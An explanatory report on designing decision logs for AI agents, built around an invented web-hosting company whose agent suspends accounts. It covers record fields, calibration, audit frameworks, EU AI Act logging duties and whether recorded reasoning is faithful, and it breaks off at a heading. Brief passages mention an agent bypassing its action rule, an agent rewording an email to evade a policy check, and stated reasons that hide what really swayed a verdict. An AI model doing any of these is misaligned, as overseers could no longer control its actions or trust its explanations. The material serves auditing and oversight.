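# Decision logs for AI agents: what to record, how to measure calibration, and how to report to affected customers

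## What a decision log is and who reads it

An AI decision log is a lasting record of the decisions an AI agent makes. Each entry, or decision record, contains what the agent concluded about one case, the reasons it gave, how confident it was and what happened next. People use the log to check whether the agent's confidence matches its results, to answer questions about individual decisions long after they were made, and to tell affected customers what happened to them.

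An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and changes things in other systems as it goes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives everyday examples: a coding agent edits files and reruns tests, a browser agent submits forms, and a service agent changes a booking. The user does not approve each step, which is much of the reason for using an agent. If nobody watched the agent work, people can only find out what happened from the records.

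In this report, a decision is the point at which the agent commits to a conclusion about a case that leads to some consequence. The agent also makes many smaller choices, such as which web page to open first, and a log that treats them all alike is hard to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a system records every token, the small pieces of text a model produces, and ends up with thousands of events and no meaningful boundary between decisions. Whoever designs the log has to draw that boundary. This is easy when cases arrive one at a time, as alerts and complaints do, but much harder for an agent that spends an afternoon rewriting a program.

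The boundary is clear in security alert triage. Monitoring software produces more alerts than a security team can read, and an agent sorts them. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes a product in which the agent labels each alert a true positive (a real threat) or a false positive (a false alarm) and attaches a confidence. A workflow configured by the customer then determines the action. Microsoft offers a similar agent, which resolves the alerts it considers false and leaves those it considers real threats open for a human analyst.

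Content moderation is moving the same way. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of its content enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had begun testing tools built on large language models. In lending, FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for financial firms, calls for records of an agent's decisions that support fair-lending analysis and let staff explain a decision to a customer who asks.

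### The invented hosting company

All sections of this report use the same invented example. A web-hosting company rents server space to shops, clubs and small firms. It receives 10,000 abuse reports a month, each claiming that a customer's site sends spam, spreads malware or breaks another of the company's rules. For each report, an agent opens the site, looks at the account's history and returns a verdict of "abusive" or "not abusive". It also returns a confidence, which is the probability it gives that its verdict is right.

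A fixed rule then turns the verdict into an action:

- If the verdict is "abusive" and the confidence is 0.9 or more, the company's system suspends the account at once.
- If the verdict is "abusive" and the confidence is below 0.9, the report goes to a human, who decides.
- If the verdict is "not abusive", the system closes the report, whatever the confidence.

So an account can go offline before any person has looked at the case. The rule is also lopsided, because a verdict of "not abusive" closes the report even at a confidence of 0.55, when the agent puts the chance of abuse at 45%. The sample workflow in Google Cloud's documentation is lopsided in the opposite direction. It closes an alert automatically only when the agent is highly confident of a false alarm, but it lets any true positive trigger a step such as blocking a user, whatever the confidence. Both designs leave some decisions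 that no human checks, and which ones go unchecked matters a great deal for measuring the agent's errors.

In one case, someone reports that a small online shop's site contains a copy of a bank's login page. The agent returns the verdict "abusive" with a confidence of 0.95, and the shop goes offline within a minute. The owner writes in to say she has never seen the page. Later sections return to this company and use its numbers.

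### Four records of one suspension

The company may well have recorded the shop's suspension in four different places.

| Record | Its entry about the shop | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| System log | At 14:02:11 the account service received a request, answered it in 84 milliseconds and reported no error | Whether the machinery worked |
| Trace | The agent opened the reported page, took a screenshot, looked up the account's age, called the language model twice and called the suspension tool | How the run went, step by step |
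| Audit log | The identity "abuse-agent" suspended account 4471 at 14:02, with a permission that the head of support had granted | Who did what, to which account, when and with what authority |
| Decision log | Report of a fake bank login page; verdict "abusive"; confidence 0.95; the agent's reasons; the 0.9 rule; account suspended; outcome unknown so far | What the agent concluded, how sure it was, why that action followed and, in time, whether the verdict was right |

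FINOS makes similar distinctions in its logging tiers. The lowest tier covers security events such as logins and refused permissions. The second adds data sources, times and tool calls, which let staff reconstruct what happened but not why. The third adds reasons and confidence.

The trace is the record people most often mistake for a decision log, because it contains so much. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) compares it to distributed tracing, which engineers use to follow one web request through many services. An agent's trace is used to reconstruct the path to a decision, and a good trace connects the prompts, retrieved material, tool calls and policy checks that led to the action. That is valuable, but the verdict is one item among dozens. Some products already show the verdict separately from the trace. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a summary with the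 verdict, confidence and an explanation, and a separate timeline of the investigation.

An audit log is useful only if the agent has its own identity. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for its triage agent. If an agent worked under an employee's account, its log entries would look like the employee's actions.

A decision record also has to be updated later, whereas the system log, the trace and the audit log describe a moment and need no changes afterwards. All four records of the shop's case can show the execution result, which is that the suspension went through. The outcome is whether the page really was a fake login page. Someone has to establish that later and add it to the decision record, along with how they established it.

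*Brain API* (2026) describes a system that decides which of several software capabilities should serve an agent's request, and includes a small comparison that shows how much the choice of record matters. The system's designers wrote down six questions an auditor might ask afterwards and tried to answer them from the record alone. An ordinary admission log, which notes one proposal and whether the checker let it through, was enough to answer two. Their fuller decision record was enough to answer all six, including which capability the system chose and whether a reader could re-derive the choice. The designers picked both the questions and the record, so the score is no surprise. In the hosting company's case, a reader can re-derive only part of the decision. Anyone who has the verdict, the 0.95 and the rule can work out that suspension had to follow, but nobody can recompute the verdict that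 way, because a language model produced it.

A record's name is a poor guide to its contents. When Google Cloud announced its alert triage agent, it used "audit log" for a record of the agent's evidence, reasoning and decisions, which this report would call a decision log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, says an audit trail should record why the agent acted, but the entry its sample code writes before each action contains only a time, a session, a function name and a phase. Open Policy Agent, a tool that other programs consult on whether to allow a request, keeps a "decision log" of its answers. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reviewed this format and several others and found none that combined a decision's context and logic with human overrides and evidence of quality. That finding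 calls for some caution because the paper proposes its own format, but a permission check plainly has no confidence level to record.

### What it takes to answer for a decision

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

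One example is an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. People then want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy and who or what was responsible.

The company can check whether the shop's suspension complied with the rule because it stored the agent's confidence. The rule allows suspension without a human at 0.9 or above, and the agent gave 0.95. Without that record, no one could tell whether the agent had complied, and Nian and colleagues point out that no quantity of other logged events makes up for one missing field. They make the same argument against relying on ordinary monitoring tools, since a dashboard of prompts and tool names may still lack the one approval or identity needed to settle the question.

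A suspension can follow the company's rule and still be wrong. An auditor could find that the company complied while an honest shop stays offline, so the decision log needs to record the outcome as well as the evidence of compliance. Even a complete log does not by itself hold anyone accountable. Shi and DiFranzo treat accountability as a procedure in which someone with standing can question the responsible party and require a correction. A log may serve as evidence, but the company still has to provide the procedure.

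### The analyst, the investigator and the customer

The analyst looks at decisions in bulk to check whether the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. If a confidence of 0.95 is accurate, about 95 of every 100 accounts the company suspends at that confidence are abusive and about five are not. If only 80 are abusive, the company is suspending four times as many innocent customers as it believes, and its 0.9 threshold is based on inaccurate confidence scores.

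An investigator wants to know why the company suspended a particular account. This may be an employee handling a complaint, a lawyer or an outside auditor. They need the page as the agent saw it, since it may have changed, and the account history and the rule as they stood at the time of the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a record as adequate only if a reader can reconstruct both the decision and its context from it.

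The customer asks what happened and what she can do about it. There is ample evidence that companies leave these questions unanswered. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 eligible public comments for *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had permanently disabled their accounts, or thought the reason was wrong. Some said they had never received an explanation, and others said strangers had broken into their accounts and used them. The commenters are not a random sample, so their comments can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show what customers ask for. The Board concluded that platforms should respect a right to detailed reasons, including the part that automation played in the review.

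An affected customer is a person or business whose account, data, money or service an agent's decision touched. The shop's owner is one. Another customer may count because the agent opened their files while investigating the shop. Someone who loses money to a fake login page after the agent has closed the report about it also counts, even if they never had a contract with the hosting company. The Oversight Board's case involved a person in that position, a journalist whom the account holder had threatened. Meta did not review the threatening posts swiftly and acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew. A company that counts only suspended accounts will miss everyone harmed by a wrongly closed report.

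### One record, three views

These readers need different things from the same entry. The analyst needs identical fields for thousands of cases, including the closed reports, and needs the confidence as a number. A label such as "high" is good enough for routing an alert, but it doesn't specify what share of verdicts should be right, so the analyst can't check it against the results. The investigator cares more about detail than uniformity, and wants the screenshot, the original complaint and the agent's full reasons.

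The customer needs a few true sentences that don't expose anyone else. The detailed record of the shop's case contains the name of the person who reported the shop, who might be a competitor or a former employee, and perhaps material from other accounts on the same server. Sending the owner everything would expose those people, but a single line about a breach of the terms of service would give her nothing to dispute. Shi and DiFranzo also note that a full account of an agent's run can expose sensitive data, while a short summary can leave out the evidence a person needs to challenge the decision.

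If the company keeps three separate records, they will disagree as soon as one of them changes. Suppose a support employee reviews the shop's case, decides that the agent misread the page and restores the account. If the employee's note stays in the support system, the analyst never learns of the error, and an investigator a year later finds a suspension that looks justified and a letter that apologises for it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view for each kind of reader, with every view tied to the same action identifier and source record. The company then stores one decision record for the shop and uses it to produce a row in the analyst's table, the investigator's file and the owner's letter. The letter includes the identifier so that the owner can quote it when she objects.

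Builders of agents seem to give customers the least attention in what they publish. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents and found that 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, while only one clearly showed a way to contest a decision. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail and could count only what was public, so some companies surely have appeal routes that they do not write about. Even so, the sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

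The hosting company's agent takes shops offline with no human involved, so the company does not qualify for the minimal logging that FINOS allows in some cases. FINOS accepts almost no retention where the stakes are low, a human oversees the work, and a leak would do more harm than the missing history. It asks for explicit reasons for customer-facing decisions and its most complete tier of records for fully autonomous systems. A detailed log is itself a store of sensitive data, which is a good reason to keep less, and *Agent-Native Applications* suggests redaction, limits on how long records are kept, or summaries in place of full content.

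## What each record should contain

A decision record should include every field needed to answer questions that people will later ask. The table below shows a full record of the shop's suspension. Both the company and the record are fictional. The company's software wrote most of the record within seconds. A support employee added the last three rows three days later, after the owner complained. The employee found that the supposedly fake login page belonged to the bank's own payment plug-in, which the shop had installed.

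| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, report and account | Decision D-20731; report R-88317; account 4471 |
| Times | Complaint received 13:57:40; screenshot taken 14:01:48; verdict reached 14:02:10 (14 September 2026, UTC) |
| Agent | "abuse-agent", release 3.4 |
| Versions | Language model of 2 September; prompt 17; page viewer 2.1; account lookup 1.8; suspension rule 5 |
| Input | Text of the complaint; screenshot and source code of the page; result of the account lookup ("opened March 2021"). Copies in the evidence store under D-20731 |
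| Verdict | "Abusive" |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
| Event the confidence refers to | The reported page is a fake login page |
| Reasons the agent gave | The page shows a bank's logo and asks for a customer number and password, but its address is not the bank's |
| Action | Suspend the account |
| What selected the action | Suspension rule 5: "abusive" with confidence of 0.9 or more |
| Execution result | Suspension ran at 14:02:11 without error |
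| Human review before the action | None; rule 5 does not require one |
| Override | 17 September, 10:20: support employee E-12 restored the account |
| Outcome | Not abusive |
| Date and source of the outcome | 17 September 2026; E-12 examined the stored screenshot and source code, knowing the agent's verdict |

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

The identifiers tie the decision to one complaint, one account and one agent. Spam reaches many people at once, so abuse reports tend to arrive in clusters. If three reports about account 4471 come in on the same afternoon, an investigator can't tell from the account number alone which one led to the suspension. The record also needs separate times for the complaint, the screenshot and the suspension, so that an investigator can compare them to find out whether the page changed before the agent acted.

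Each record should include version numbers so that the company can trace a change in results to its cause. Wrongful suspensions might double in a month when the company replaced the model and, a week later, rewrote the prompt. The company could tell which change caused the increase only if each record included both versions. The page viewer's version matters too, because a new release that no longer loads images could do just as much harm. The rule's version is needed to judge a decision by the policy in force at the time. If the company lowered its threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 in August, a suspension at 0.92 would have broken the rule in July but followed it in September.

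The recorded input has to be a copy of what the agent saw. A link is not enough, because people who run fake login pages often show them only to some visitors. Without the copy, nobody can tell whether the agent misread good evidence or drew a sensible conclusion from a page that failed to load, and those problems need different fixes.

The verdict needs its own field with a short list of permitted values. A sentence such as "this looks like phishing, though the account is old" is useful as a reason, but an analyst can't count verdicts written that way across thousands of records. The action can't replace the verdict, because the same action can follow from different verdicts once the company changes its rule for acting on them.

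Each record should state which event the agent's confidence refers to. A confidence of 0.95 could be the probability that the page is a fake login page, that the shop's owner put it there, or that an experienced reviewer would uphold the suspension. If a criminal had broken into the site and planted a fake page, the page would be fake but the owner would be innocent. An analyst who didn't know which event the agent meant might count that case as either an error or a success, and any later check of the agent's calibration would depend on that guess. The agent's stated reasons help a reader follow the verdict, but they may not be its real reasons.

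The record must also show what selected the action. An entry that reads "Account suspended" could mean that the 0.9 rule triggered the suspension, that an employee ordered it, or that an agent called the suspension tool on its own initiative. The company can fix a faulty rule by changing its threshold, but an agent that bypassed the rule is a much more serious problem.

If a human took part in the decision, the record needs to include who they were, when they decided, what information they saw and why they agreed or disagreed with the agent. An entry of "approved" without a time can't show that the approval came before the suspension. When a human overrides the agent, the record must also keep the agent's original verdict. If employee E-12 had replaced "abusive" with "not abusive", the log would no longer contain the agent's mistake, and the agent would look more accurate than it is.

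The outcome needs a date because the facts can change after the decision. A site that is clean on 17 September may have hosted malware on the 14th. The outcome also needs a source because some sources are more reliable than others. E-12, who knew the agent's verdict, is a weaker source than an expert who didn't. Until someone has checked the case, the outcome field should contain "not yet established", so that nobody mistakes an unexamined case for a correct one.

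### Verdict, action and execution result

These three fields often agree, but merging them would hide any differences, as the shop's case and two more invented cases show.

| Case | Verdict and confidence | Action | Execution result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | "Abusive", 0.95 | Suspend | Ran | Not abusive |
| Chess club | "Abusive", 0.72 | Send to a human, who left the site online | Case reached the reviewer | Not abusive |
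| Malware site | "Abusive", 0.98 | Suspend | Failed; the account service timed out | Abusive |

The chess club had emailed its newsletter to 4,000 members, and one of them reported it as spam. The agent wrongly agreed with the complaint, but its confidence was below 0.9, so the report went to a human, who left the site online after seeing that the members had signed up. A company that counts only wrongful suspensions would miss this error. If it took the clean record as a reason to drop human review, it would start suspending clubs for their newsletters.

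By contrast, the agent judged the malware site correctly and the rule selected the right action, but the suspension never took effect, so the site kept infecting visitors for six hours. A log with one field for success or failure would list this as a failure and the shop's case as a success. The company would then look for a fault in the agent's judgement when it needed to repair the connection to the account service.

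### Five conditions for an audit

The fields listed so far come from imagining questions people might ask. Nian and colleagues start instead from what an auditor's finding must contain to be defensible. They write the finding as five parts, (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*): the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a property of the agent system, and they call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

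| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers, and how much is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
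| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or system that started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | A four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

The paper pairs each dimension with two measures, and the table lists those used to decide whether a run counts as auditable. Action recoverability needs both of its measures, because one can be high while the other is low. Suppose the agent's run on the shop contains three relevant actions: opening the page, looking up the account and suspending it. All three are in the record, so coverage is 100%. But an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct the lookup, and the record holds only the tool's name and the time, without the account number or the data that came back. The record therefore has half of the needed fields for the lookup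 and all of them for the other two actions, so the average share of fields recorded is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 83%.

A log can record an action accurately but omit context that changes its meaning. In Nian and colleagues' example of an office agent that sends an email, the record may show the email and the customer data behind it, but omit that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent reworded it, and that a human approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a normal email from an attempt to get around the check.

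A run counts as auditable when each of the main measures reaches a threshold that the organisation sets. Nian and colleagues give no advice on where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They acknowledge that their argument for exactly five dimensions is informal.

The bigger limitation for a decision log is that all five dimensions concern compliance, so a record could score perfectly on all of them with an empty outcome field. The framework covers little of what an analyst needs, although it includes most of what an investigator would look for.

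### A rule that nobody can check

The paper's most useful result for someone designing a record is Proposition 1. Let *π* be a rule that a computer could check, and let *F* be the set of fields needed to check it. If even one field in *F* is missing from the record of every step in the agent's run that could supply those fields, the answer for *π* is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "comply" or "violate". This follows almost directly from the definition of *F*, and Nian and colleagues say themselves that the result is not deep.

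Suppose the hosting company has a rule that says "no suspension without a check of the customer's earlier reports". To check it, an auditor needs to know:

- which account the company suspended, and when
- whether the agent looked up earlier reports before that time
- which account that lookup was about

The shop's record shows that the agent used the account lookup and got back an opening date of March 2021. The lookup may also have returned earlier reports, with the software saving only the date, or the agent may never have asked for them. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the agent followed the rule for this suspension, or for any other that the company recorded in the same way. More screenshots or more detailed reasons would not help.

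We can safely infer a violation from the gap only if the software reliably records every check, because otherwise a check could have happened without leaving an entry. Nian and colleagues treat the difference between a step that never happened and one that nobody recorded as an open problem, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The hosting company can do something simpler and add one row: "Earlier reports checked: account 4471, 14:01:52, none found." The row includes "none found" because an empty field could mean either that there were no reports or that nobody looked.

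The proposition doesn't guarantee that a record containing the needed field will answer the auditor's question. Suppose the lookup entry omits the account number but the suspension entry includes it. The record now contains an account number, but the auditor still can't tell whether the agent looked up account 4471 or the one next to it. Anyone turning a rule into a list of fields should therefore write "account that the lookup queried", not just "account number".

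A missing field can't be added later if no trace of the information survives, so the company should write its rules first, derive the fields from them, and only then switch the agent on. This method covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a machine can check. It doesn't cover a rule that the agent must "give proper weight" to earlier reports, because the agent could look them up and then ignore them.

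### Three published designs

Companies can build on existing work. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for agents. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and the current version dates from August 2026. FSI-AgentGov's *Template: Decision Log Schema* is for organisations that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. FINOS describes tiers of logging but does not define a format, so its column below gives the tier where there is one.

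| Field | Sharif | *Template* | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Required | Required | Times from Tier 1 |
| Versions | Agent version required; model and tool versions optional | Agent version required; model fingerprint and policy version recommended | Not listed |
| Input | Hash only, optional | Short summary and source identifiers required | Data sources from Tier 1 |
| Verdict | Kind of decision required, such as "classify"; no field for the conclusion | Kind of decision required, such as "Recommend"; no field for the conclusion | "Final decisions" from Tier 1 |
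| Reasons | Hash only, optional | Optional codes for causes of uncertainty | In plain language from Tier 2 |
| Confidence | Number from 0 to 1, optional | High, medium or low, required | From Tier 2, "when feasible" |
| Action and its rule | Action required; policy reference optional | Whether the agent attempted an action, and policy identifiers, required | Tool calls from Tier 1; business rules in the detailed guidance |
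| Execution result | Required, under the name "outcome" | Required, in one field with permission | Actions and their effects in the detailed guidance |
| Human review | Optional entry for an override | Need for review required; its result optional | When and how a human affected the decision |
| Outcome | No field | No field | Advice to track "ultimate outcomes"; no defined field |

Sharif's format is strong on order and timing but much weaker on content. Each record must show whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, so that a company can prove it blocked something in advance rather than just noting it later. The format bars raw inputs and outputs from the record and replaces them with hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data. Anyone who has the original data, such as a screenshot, can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data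 from the hash. Sharif lets companies keep the originals in a separate, restricted store, which is a sensible way to protect privacy. If the store loses them, though, an investigator can't recover what the agent saw from the record alone.

The same approach applies to the details of tool calls. A record in this format would show that the agent called the suspension tool but would hold the account number only inside a hash. An investigator who already suspects that the account was 4471 can compute the hash and compare it with the record. Anyone else needs the separate store to check even the rule about earlier reports.

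The FSI-AgentGov *Template* has no field for reasoning, even though its title includes "Reasoning + Confidence". Its strictest rules use confidence bands to limit autonomy, allowing an agent to act alone only when its confidence is high. Each organisation must define the bands itself. The template recommends monthly or quarterly calibration reviews on samples of decisions, but it has no field for the reviewers' findings.

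None of the three defines a field for the outcome in the sense used here. The *Template* comes closest with a field for the result of human review, which can be "Rejected" or "Modified", but this shows only whether a reviewer agreed. For the hosting company's most drastic decisions, the suspensions that no human reviews, the field would contain "NotRequired" or be empty.

Sharif's format makes this worse by using the word "outcome" for values such as "success", "failure" and "denied". In a record written before the action, "success" means only that the action was permitted, while in one written afterwards it means that the action ran. Suppose the hosting company suspends 100 accounts and 20 of the customers are innocent. The log would contain "success" 100 times, and a manager could easily conclude that all 100 suspensions were correct.

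Without an outcome field, the company can't calculate from the log alone how often decisions made with a confidence of 0.95 were right. It must piece the results together from support tickets, appeals and spreadsheets, and it loses every case where those don't include the decision's identifier. The company can easily avoid this by adding the outcome, its date and its source as a later entry with the same identifier, leaving the original entry unchanged.

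### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets logging requirements only for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into some regulated products. The list does not name suspending web-hosting accounts, so the invented company probably has no duty under Article 12. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation has to work out for itself whether a use is high-risk.

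The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is short. High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12(2), the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping with post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing check on a system after its release
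- letting the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor how it operates

A third paragraph lists the minimum entries for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. They include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for other high-risk systems, and it does not mention confidence, reasons or outcomes.

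It is therefore debatable how much detail the three purposes require. FINOS considers that its Tier 1, which leaves out the agent's reasons, falls short of Article 12(1) for high-risk systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) more cautiously accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty. It finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, which requires that humans be able to oversee the system effectively. The cautious reading fits the text better, because Article 12(1) requires only automatic recording of events, which a Tier 1 log provides. But the second purpose gives some support to an outcome field, since a provider would struggle to monitor a system's performance with a log that never shows whether the system was right.

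The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates, set in the amended *Article 113*, apply to the whole section that contains Article 12.

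Late technical standards were one reason for the change. According to the regulation, the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* reports that no standard for Article 12 logging is finished and names two drafts to watch: prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logging. The article is undated and its author is building a log-signing product, so a company should check both standards bodies' catalogues before relying on either draft.

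Sharif's draft is a poor guide to all of this. It is one person's submission, it expires in February 2027, and its front page says to cite it only as work in progress. It gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk logging, although the EU's Official Journal had published the postponement almost four weeks earlier. It also claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, which it does not. Its compliance checklist treats the biometric entries as mandatory for every high-risk system and cites a fourth paragraph that does not exist. The draft also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes. An engineer using the checklist would add a field for a biometric database that the agent never searches, and would not learn of the three purposes.

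### Recording what people did

Article 12 refers to "events", which most logging tools treat as things that happen inside the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that recording these is not enough when people and AI work together. A log can contain the inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but miss the actual failure. For example, nobody may have known who was in charge of the decision, a reviewer may have approved it without looking, or an attempt to correct a mistake may have had no effect. The paper calls this missing information the interaction-trace gap.

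The paper's proposed record covers transfers of authority, the system's intended and actual roles, points where a human exercised oversight, attempts at repair, signs that the parties shared an understanding of the case, and who owned the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. These examples show that such failures can occur, but not how common they are or whether the extra fields would have prevented them.

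The hosting company's log could show that a human approved the suspension of a gardening firm after the agent returned "abusive" at 0.8, but omit that the reviewer approved 60 cases in ten minutes and never opened the page. Or suppose an employee restores a wrongly suspended account, but nobody passes on the correction, so the agent suspends the account again after a second complaint about the same page. Each step would look normal in a log of system events, even though the customer was cut off twice for the same mistake.

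The legal part of the argument is weaker than the practical part. The paper claims that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12, but the article's wording does not support so strong a claim. Article 14 is a better basis for the argument, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* suggests, though that paper adds that a good record is only evidence of oversight, not a substitute for it. A security checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, also supports the argument. *Agentic process evidence* quotes its requirement that logs of critical actions include the approver's identity.

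Recording more does have drawbacks, but storage is a minor one. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, so even ten such records for each of the hosting company's 10,000 monthly reports would need at most 200 megabytes. The delay is also small, with Nian and colleagues measuring a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a tool, developed by members of their group, that checks and records each action before it runs. Written reasons are more expensive because the model has to generate extra text, and FINOS warns that they add significantly to the bill.

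Recording the people who oversee an AI raises harder problems. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tracing tool, partly to debug its AI and partly to prepare for Article 12. The tool recorded use by each client organisation, but not by each person who oversaw the results. Adding that would have meant changing how users log in and how the system stores its logs, and might have conflicted with privacy. If a log shows how long each reviewer spent on each case, a manager may also use it to push reviewers to work faster.

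For the hosting company, a reasonable compromise is to add the interaction fields only where a human can change what happens to a customer. Each of those cases needs a code for the reviewer, when they opened and decided the case, what they saw, their decision and their reason. The agent must receive any correction when it next handles a case about the same account. Sharif allows either a pseudonym or a role name for the reviewer, but a pseudonym is better here. If the gardening firm appeals and every entry reads only "support", nobody can tell whether the person deciding the appeal also approved the suspension.

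## What recorded reasoning can and cannot show

The agent's reasons in the shop's record mention the bank's logo, the password form and the wrong address. A language model wrote these reasons, and they may not describe what caused the suspension. Their usefulness to an investigator depends on when the model wrote them and whether the details they mention affected the verdict.

### Four texts that end up in the same field

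Companies log four different texts under the name "reasoning".

| Text | When a model writes it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Working text | Before the verdict | What the model wrote on its way to the verdict, including ideas it dropped |
| Provider's summary | After some or all of the working text | Roughly what the working text contained |
| Short rationale | In the same reply as the verdict | The justification the agent offered at the time |
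| Later explanation | On request, days or months afterwards | How a model would justify the verdict from the surviving record |

Working text, also called a chain of thought, is the closest a log can get to the decision as it happened, because a language model writes one token after another and each can influence those that follow. But many companies can't get this text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the raw text and can see how many tokens it took, but they can't read it. Anthropic also returns a summary at most. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can record the raw text itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises anyone hosting the gpt-oss models to return the raw text by default.

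A provider's summary is one step further from the decision. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an older page of its documentation, a different model from the one the customer called writes the summary, and the way it summarises may change. The summary may also be missing, since OpenAI sends one only on request and Anthropic returns an empty field by default on many models. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 forecast rulings of the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions, and the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The model still used between 1,700 and 3,550 tokens of working text per case on average, so an empty summary doesn't mean the model did little reasoning. The hosting company should check what its provider returns before it switches the agent on, because it may otherwise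 not notice missing summaries until a customer appeals.

The shop's record gives the agent's reasons as a short rationale. A reason written after the word "abusive" can't have influenced that word, so the company should have the agent write its reasons before its verdict. FINOS wants the reasoning logged before the agent calls a tool. Writing the reasons first allows them to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they do.

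Suppose the shop's owner asks six months later why her site went offline, and a support employee passes the question to the agent. The language model, which may be a newer release than the one that made the decision, has no memory of the case. It writes a plausible account from whatever the employee gives it. The account may help the employee navigate a long record, but it adds no evidence about the original decision. FINOS recommends capturing decision information as it arises rather than reconstructing it afterwards. If the company keeps the later explanation, it should add it to the record with its own date, so that nobody mistakes it for the reason the agent gave at the time.

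### Faithful reasons

A stated reason is faithful if it influenced the verdict. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, which calls an account faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An account can be unfaithful because it includes a factor that played no part in the prediction or omits one that did.

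The log can record the agent's real reason for a decision that was wrong. The agent may really have suspended the shop because the page's address was not the bank's, even though the page was harmless.

To test whether stated reasons are faithful, researchers change one item in the input, run the case again and check whether the verdict and the stated reason change together. Reading the reasons is not enough, however sensible they sound. Suppose the complaint about the shop included the unverified sentence "I work for the bank's security team". The hosting company takes its stored copy of the case and disconnects the suspension tool. It then runs each version 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The results below are invented.

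| Version of the case | "Abusive" verdicts in 20 runs | Runs of the unchanged case whose reasons mention the item |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | Not applicable |
| Same page, at an address the bank owns | 3 | 20 (the address) |
| Complaint without the sentence about the security team | 9 | 0 (the sentence) |

When the page moves to the bank's own address, most of the verdicts change, and the agent now cites the address as a sign that the page is genuine. The address was therefore a faithful reason. The sentence about the security team also influenced the verdicts, since deleting it removes ten of the 19 "abusive" ones, but the agent never mentions it. An investigator who read only the reasons would not learn that a stranger can make a shop's suspension much more likely by claiming to work for a bank.

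This test can miss an influence. If the company deletes the bank's logo and the verdicts stay the same, the logo may still have mattered, because the password form could be enough to produce the same verdict without it. The reruns also show only how the agent tends to handle the case, and can't prove what caused the verdict in the single run on 14 September. The company can do these reruns only if it has kept the inputs and can still call the same version of the model.

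### What the hint experiments found

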